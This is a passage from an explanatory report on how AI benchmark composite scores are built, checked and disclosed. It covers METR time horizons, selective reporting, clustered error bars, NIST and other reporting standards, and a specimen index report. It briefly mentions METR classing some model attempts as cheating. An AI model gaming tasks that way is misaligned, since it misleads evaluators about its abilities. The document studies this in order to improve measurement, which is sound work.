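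METR doesn't consider any of the three figures robust. None of its tasks is longer than about 30 hours, so the two larger figures are extrapolations far beyond the data. METR used the long-term trend and benchmark scores that OpenAI shared to judge that Sol was not significantly ahead of other leading models. OpenAI had to approve METR's post before publication, although METR says this didn't change its conclusions.

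An outsider could repeat this comparison only if METR published which attempts it classed as cheating. A table of passes and failures wouldn't be enough, because the classification already determines which attempts count as passes.

### What other analysts found in METR's data

Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, questioned METR's assumption that tasks get steadily harder for AI as the time humans take to complete them increases. They instead estimated the relationship from data on 228 tasks and 26 models. Difficulty barely changed between 2 and 30 minutes but rose fairly steadily elsewhere. Increasing a time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than increasing it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

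The re-analysis's two statistical models predicted results on withheld task families better than a strong version of METR's method did on all 12 measures. Most of the improvement came from AI models with time horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, and some of the new estimates for these models fell outside METR's 95% intervals. The re-analysis does not challenge the exponential growth in time horizons, and it changes the interpretation of some steps in that growth more than the overall trend.

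The researchers also found that repeated attempts by the same AI model at the same task usually had the same outcome. In 83% of these sets of attempts, every attempt had the same outcome, compared with the 60% or so expected if the attempts were independent. Running a model eight times on one task therefore provides much less information than running it once on each of eight different tasks.

More long tasks would also help. *How to game the METR plot* points out that METR's older suite had only 14 tasks lasting one to four hours, the range that mattered most for leading models in 2025. When METR (2026) enlarged the suite in January, it increased the number of tasks lasting at least eight hours from 14 to 31, and the upper limit for Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 to 2.3 times its estimated time horizon.

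### What recomputation can't detect

A score matrix contains only the results that somebody chose to publish. Suppose B's score of 40 on the third test was the best of several runs that averaged 34. With the average, B's overall score would be 58.7 and A would lead. But every analysis in the grid uses 40, and the matrix doesn't show that there were other runs.

Withheld benchmarks cause a similar problem. If A scored 70 and B scored 50 on an unpublished fourth test, A would lead 62.5 to 58. A leave-one-out check can show how the scores change when a known test is removed, but not how they would change if an unknown one were included.

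Lin and Lin simulated selective reporting by hiding three-quarters of the scores in a nearly complete matrix of scores for 30 models. When they hid scores at random, models moved an average of 3.7 places from their rank in the full data. The average shift was 5.0 places when high scores were much more likely to remain, and 6.6 when low scores were. The researchers could measure these shifts only because they had the hidden scores. They can't tell how much selective reporting there was among the developer-reported scores in their main dataset.

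Recomputation also can't reveal an error that every source shares. If several leaderboards copy a developer's figure, their agreement is not further evidence that the figure is right, and a faulty answer key affects every index that uses the benchmark. METR had measured human times for only five of its 31 longest tasks and estimated the rest. Nguyen and Fithian took the recorded times as given, so if METR's estimates are double the true times, the longest time horizons in their re-analysis will be too long as well. Finding that error would require timing people on the tasks.

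## Standards proposed for reporting composite scores

Outsiders can make most of the checks described so far only if the publisher discloses how the components are weighted, the number of runs and the results on individual questions. Several groups have proposed disclosure standards. Most of the AI proposals concern single benchmarks, so the fullest guidance on combining results still comes from economics.

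### The handbook for ranking countries

The OECD and the European Commission published the *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* in 2008 for people who build indexes that rank countries, for example by technological development. Its ten steps apply to AI scores with little change.

| Step | What it means for an AI index |
|---|---|
| 1. Theoretical framework | Define the construct and its parts |
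| 2. Data selection | Justify each benchmark |
| 3. Missing data | Explain how the index treats models with missing scores |
| 4. Multivariate analysis | Check which benchmarks rise and fall together |
| 5. Normalisation | Put the scores on a common scale |
| 6. Weighting and aggregation | Choose the weights and the type of average |
| 7. Uncertainty and sensitivity analysis | Recompute the index with other defensible choices |
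| 8. Return to the data | Show which benchmarks drive each model's score |
| 9. Links to other indicators | Compare the index with other measures |
| 10. Presentation | Display the results without misleading readers |

The seventh step matters because most of the earlier ones involve a choice that the publisher could reasonably have made differently. In an uncertainty analysis, the publisher varies these choices together, as in the full grid described earlier. In a sensitivity analysis, the publisher works out how much each choice contributes to the movement in the scores or ranks. One common measure is:

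share due to a choice = variance of the average results under each of its options / variance of all the results

With all three tests included and the results averaged over the two sets of weights, model A from the earlier examples leads model B by about 0.7 points under the arithmetic mean, but B leads by about 2.6 points under the geometric mean. The type of mean accounts for about 60% of the variance in the gap, and the weights account for nearly all the rest. A publisher of this index should therefore take particular care to justify its choice of mean.

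The handbook doesn't cover some problems specific to AI. For example, a developer can test 27 versions of a model and submit the best, whereas a country usually has one official unemployment rate.

### What benchmark papers leave out

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 papers that introduced benchmarks for language models. The team started with 46,114 papers from leading conferences, narrowed them down with keywords and a language model, and had 29 experts review those that remained.

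| Practice | Share of the 445 papers |
|---|---|
| Defined what the benchmark measures | 78.2% |
| Gave evidence that the benchmark measures it | 53.4% |
| Compared the benchmark with similar ones | 35.2% |
| Compared models with people | 32.4% |
| Used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results | 16.0% |

The second figure is generous because the reviewers counted authors' suggestions that their design better captured what users want as evidence. Almost half of the definitions were of contested concepts, such as harmlessness. The team reviewed a random sample of 46 papers twice, and agreement was only moderate, at 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The review stops at 2024, so it leaves out the newer tests in the current Artificial Analysis index.

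Bean and colleagues turned their findings into a checklist with eight headings. They recommend that a benchmark's creators define the concept they are measuring, avoid testing unrelated skills, choose representative test items, explain any reuse of older data, prepare for leaked answers, compare models statistically, analyse errors and argue for the benchmark's validity. If the concept has several parts, creators should measure each separately. They can skip checklist items that don't fit, but should publish the checklist with a reason for each omission.

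As an example, the researchers applied the checklist to GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. They judged it generally valid as a measure of school maths, but wanted a clearer argument that it measures logical reasoning. They also recommended adding a held-out set of problems, because models had done significantly worse on newly written questions of the same kind.

### Error bars for questions that belong together

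The usual standard error assumes that each question is an independent draw from a larger pool. Many benchmarks break this assumption by asking several questions about one passage. A model that misreads the passage may get them all wrong, so ten questions on one passage provide less evidence than ten questions on ten passages. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, the origin of much current practice, recommends a clustered standard error for such cases:

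clustered SE = √(SE² + (1/n²) × Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄))

SE is the usual standard error, n the number of questions, sᵢ the score on question i, and s̄ the mean score. The sum covers every ordered pair of different questions in the same cluster, such as those about one passage. If a model tends to get the questions in a cluster all right or all wrong, the products are mostly positive and the standard error grows. The products roughly cancel when results within a cluster are unrelated, so the usual formula is then approximately correct.

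Suppose a model scores 70% on 500 questions about 100 passages, and gets the five questions on each passage either all right or all wrong. The usual standard error is 2.05 points. But the test in effect has only 100 questions, so the clustered standard error is 4.6 points.

Miller calculated both kinds of error for Anthropic models on three real benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Type of cluster | Usual SE | Clustered SE |
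|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | Questions on one passage | 0.44 | 1.34 |
| RACE-H | Questions on one passage | 0.46 | 0.51 |
| MGSM | One maths problem in several languages | 0.86 | 1.62 |

On DROP, the usual formula would make the score look three times as precise as it was. Any index that included DROP and used it would also have too narrow a confidence interval.

When two models take the same test, Miller recommends calculating the standard error of the gap between them:

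SE of the gap = √(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2 × r × SE_A × SE_B)

The correlation r measures how much the two models succeed and fail on the same questions. If each model has a standard error of 2.05 points and r is 0.5, the 95% margin on the gap between their scores is 4.0 points, compared with 5.7 if we ignored the correlation. Readers can't calculate r from the two average scores, so the publisher has to release either r or the results for each question.

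### Two meanings of accuracy

The right interval also depends on what the score is meant to estimate. In February 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published AI 800-3, a report on statistical models for AI evaluation. NIST's summary of the report, *New Report*, distinguishes benchmark accuracy (performance on the questions in the benchmark) from generalised accuracy (performance on the wider set of similar questions).

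For the earlier example of a model with an expected score of 75.8% on GPQA Diamond, the 95% margin after one run is 3.1 points for benchmark accuracy and 6.0 for generalised accuracy. After 16 runs, the margins are 0.8 and 5.1. One model can therefore be clearly better than another on the benchmark without being clearly better at questions of that kind. The interval that Artificial Analysis gave for version 4.0 of its index describes only benchmark accuracy.

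NIST also recommends generalised linear mixed models, which treat the questions as a random sample and estimate how hard each one is. In the simplest version:

log-odds of a correct answer = the model's ability − the question's difficulty

The method is close to item response theory. In tests on 22 AI models and three benchmarks, it gave narrower intervals for generalised accuracy than simpler methods did, but it requires more assumptions. It can also reveal oddities in a benchmark. On GPQA Diamond, for example, the question writers' difficulty labels were only weakly related to how hard the questions were for the models.

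### Advice on running and documenting tests

NIST's AI 800-2 sets out voluntary practices for running an automated benchmark, from choosing it to reporting the results. NIST invited comments on the first public draft until 31 March 2026, according to its *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. Executive Gov's *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices* reports that the draft recommends that evaluators state the construct being measured and the intended use, give confidence intervals or standard errors, and qualify their claims. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reports that the NIST centre responsible, CAISI, is now called CAISSI, so a final version may appear under the new name.

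In July, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which represents nine countries and the European Union, built on this work in *Best Practice* (2026). *Best Practice* still refers readers to the January draft of AI 800-2. It advises evaluators to number each version of a test, run several trials per question, and keep full logs with the model version and settings.

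The International Network's most useful advice is to adjust the prompt on one set of questions and compute the final score on another, with 20% to 30% of the questions reserved for the final score as a starting point. An evaluator who keeps adjusting a prompt until the score rises, then reports that score, has in effect picked the best of many attempts. Using fewer questions makes the final score noisier. If an evaluator reserves a quarter of a 500-question test, the standard error for a model that scores 70% rises from 2.05 to 4.1 percentage points. An evaluator with many questions can reserve a larger share.

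### Reports on dangerous capabilities

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposed a standard for developers' reports on whether their models could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. Version 1 has 28 criteria, some of which are alternatives for different kinds of test. They cover the number of questions and runs, the exact model version, the safeguards active during testing, the uncertainty in the results, and a comparison with people or a reason for not making one.

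The developer should also say what results would show that a model has or lacks the dangerous capability, what evidence would prove the report's conclusions wrong, and whether it registered this evidence in advance. If a developer announces that any score above 40% would be a concern and its next model scores 45%, the developer can still argue that the model is safe, but readers will know that it has changed its standard.

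Some details of these tests could help an attacker. McCaslin and colleagues recommend that the developer leave them out of the public report, give them to an independent body such as a national AI safety institute, and publish a statement from that body. The same approach could work for any index with private tests.

### Deciding on the analysis in advance

Pre-registration means publishing a dated plan for a study before collecting the data. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) includes it among 33 guidelines for experiments that randomly assign people to work with or without AI. Researchers should report whether they followed the plan and explain any departures from it. Results from the planned analyses are confirmatory, and results from analyses added later are exploratory.

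An exploratory result may well be true, but it needs a test on new data, because the researchers may have looked at many possible results before finding it. The guidelines also require new claims about AI's effects to have a p-value below 0.005 instead of the usual 0.05. With 20 independent comparisons and no real differences, this reduces the chance of at least one false alarm from 64% to about 10%.

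The guidelines don't cover studies that use only benchmarks, and nobody has yet tested whether following them improves research. But the International Network considers pre-registration best practice for AI evaluations too. In its version, evaluators draft the results report and get it approved before they start setting up the model for testing.

The publisher of an index can pre-register its analysis of the next model's scores, though not of scores it has already seen. The plan would list the tests, weights, harness, treatment of missing scores and main comparison. Anthropic's slope ratios for Claude Mythos Preview ranged from 1.86 to 4.3, depending on the breakpoint. If the company had registered a rule for choosing the breakpoint before testing the model, it would have had one confirmatory ratio, and readers could have treated the others as exploratory.

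### What the law requires

All the standards described so far are voluntary, but the EU's AI Act requires companies that provide the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them for serious risks. A company can follow the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to show that it complies, but doesn't have to sign it.

The International Network notes that Appendix 3 of the Code's safety and security chapter requires evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. Roughly, the results must be sound under the test conditions and provide some evidence about behaviour outside the test, and others must be able to obtain them by the same method.

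These requirements apply to risk evaluations by model providers. They don't apply when Artificial Analysis, Epoch AI or Arena rank other companies' models, or to an advertisement based on a coding average. Anthropic's AECI is a harder case, because the company uses it to help judge a risk from automated AI research. If Anthropic relied on the AECI in a risk assessment under the Code, the score would probably have to meet the three requirements.

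California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, as passed in 2025, requires large developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments and say how far outside evaluators were involved. It also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. A made-up safety score could break that rule, but an inflated maths score almost certainly wouldn't. The act doesn't require an independent audit. Where a law does, an auditor checking whether a developer followed its own safety plan would have to examine a headline score only if the plan relied on it. General laws against deceptive advertising can apply to capability claims, but they don't require publishers to disclose a score's component weights or uncertainty intervals.

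### The proposals compared

The table shows what four of the proposals explicitly recommend. It doesn't list NIST's draft AI 800-2 separately because the International Network's guide builds on that draft.

| Demand | OECD handbook | Bean and colleagues | STREAM | International Network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated construct | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Reasons for including each test | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
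| Weights | Yes | No | No | No |
| Number of attempts | No | No | Runs of the test | Runs, and settings tried and discarded |
| Intervals | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Sensitivity range | Yes | No | Results under other test conditions | Effect of each change to the prompt or settings |
| Item-level data | Scores on each component | No | One example question and answer | Full logs, but not necessarily public |
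| Conflicts of interest | No | No | No | No |
| Version history | No | Changes to reused datasets | Model version only | Numbered test versions |

Only the handbook covers the weights, because the other three deal with individual benchmarks. None of the four covers conflicts of interest, which is a serious omission when developers fund benchmarks and evaluators have investors. They also don't cover how many versions of a model a developer tried before choosing one to report. An index publisher would therefore have to combine the handbook with the AI proposals and add requirements on these two points.

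### How far publishers comply

There is little direct evidence on compliance. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compares three reports on leading models against STREAM, but the developers published those reports before the standard existed. The comparison is therefore a baseline for later reports but can't show whether developers follow the standard.

The indexes covered earlier meet only some of the proposed standards. Artificial Analysis publishes its weights but no current confidence interval. Anthropic publishes confidence intervals for the AECI but doesn't list the benchmarks it includes. Epoch AI publishes its method and confidence intervals, but it cannot know how many versions developers tried before reporting a score.

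NIST tested its own composite measure, CoRIx, in a pilot evaluation. In its report on the pilot, NIST listed two remaining tasks, weighting the indicators and carrying measurement uncertainty through to the final result.

### A specimen report

This report on an invented index covers all nine demands.

| Item | Office Task Index, version 1.2 |
|---|---|
| Construct | Accuracy on routine office tasks in English |
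| Tests and reasons | Invoices (400 questions on 100 documents), Scheduling (300 tasks) and Letters (200 tasks). These were the three most time-consuming tasks in a survey of offices. |
| Weights | 40%, 30% and 30%, based on working time in the survey |
| Attempts | One run per model. P's developer tried six versions on separate practice questions and submitted one. Q's developer tried one. |
| Scores | Model P: 82, 71 and 64, for an index of 73.3 ± 3.4. Model Q: 78, 70 and 66, for an index of 72.0 ± 3.5. |
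| Main comparison, registered in advance | P leads by 1.3 ± 3.4. The margins are 95% intervals for new questions of the same kinds. |
| Sensitivity | P leads by 1.0 with equal weights and 1.1 with a geometric mean. P leads by 2.7 without Letters and 1.4 without Scheduling. Q leads by 0.5 without Invoices. |
| Item-level data | Public file of right and wrong answers to all 900 items. The text of 90 is public, and an outside reviewer has read the rest. |
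| Conflicts of interest | Q's developer is a customer of the publisher. It has not seen the private items. |
| Version history | Version 1.2 replaced 12 faulty Scheduling tasks. On version 1.1, P led by 1.1. |
| Conclusion | The results don't show which model is better at these tasks. They are not evidence about safety. |

The Invoices test has four questions per document, so its margins are calculated with the clustered formula, assuming a correlation of 0.4 between results on the same document. With the usual formula, the margin on P's index would be 2.9 points instead of 3.4. The margin on the gap is calculated assuming a correlation of 0.5 between the two models' results on each test.

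P's 4-point lead on Invoices is exploratory, because the registered comparison was between the overall scores. The lead is smaller than its 5.8-point margin of error, so it could easily be due to chance. An ordinary press release could truthfully report that P came first with 73.3, but that would leave out almost everything a buyer needs to know.

### Cost, leaks and box-ticking

Much of the information these standards require takes little work to report, which partly answers the objection that they are too burdensome. A publisher already knows its weights, funding and version history, and can calculate intervals from results it already has. *evalci* (2026) describes a free Python library that handles clusters and paired comparisons.

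Repeated runs are expensive, and each additional run helps less. In Miller's example, where question difficulty is evenly spread, four runs per question halve the variance of the score, and no number of runs can reduce it by more than two-thirds. Using four times as many questions would cost about the same to run and reduce the variance by three-quarters, though someone would have to write the extra questions. The International Network says it is still an open question what evaluators with small budgets should prioritise. It seems sensible for them to start with the disclosures that cost nothing.

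Another objection is that publishing item-level data could leak private questions. Even if the publisher releases only the right and wrong marks, in random order, a developer whose servers received the questions might work out which mark belongs to which question, especially if it submits many models. Delaying the release until the publisher has replaced the questions would remove most of that risk.

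Testing models in a closed environment gives more protection. In July 2026, NIST launched a programme to test models on data that stay hidden from developers, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program*. Outside groups can contribute the data and see how leading models perform. The first tests, in quantum science, genomics and public safety, are for models that process both images and text, so the programme doesn't yet help with most headline scores.

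The hardest objection to answer is that publishers may meet every reporting requirement without improving the score. McCaslin and colleagues state that STREAM assesses the quality of reporting, not of the tests. A fully documented R-Judge score would still reward a program that labels everything "unsafe". Statistical software doesn't guarantee understanding of the statistics either. *evalci* attributes Miller's threefold difference in standard errors to asking a model the same question repeatedly, but the difference arose from asking different questions about the same passage.

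Disclosure makes such faults easier to find. Anyone who knows R-Judge's formula and the number of unsafe records can calculate the score of a program that always answers "unsafe". The *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* distinguishes between saying that a check took place, sharing its results, and having an independent party confirm them. Anthropic said that its slope ratio was "relatively stable" when it removed groups of benchmarks, which meets the first level. Publishing the ratios would meet the second, and letting an outsider run the code on the private scores would meet the third. A checklist that recorded the level for each item would be harder to satisfy with a bare "yes".
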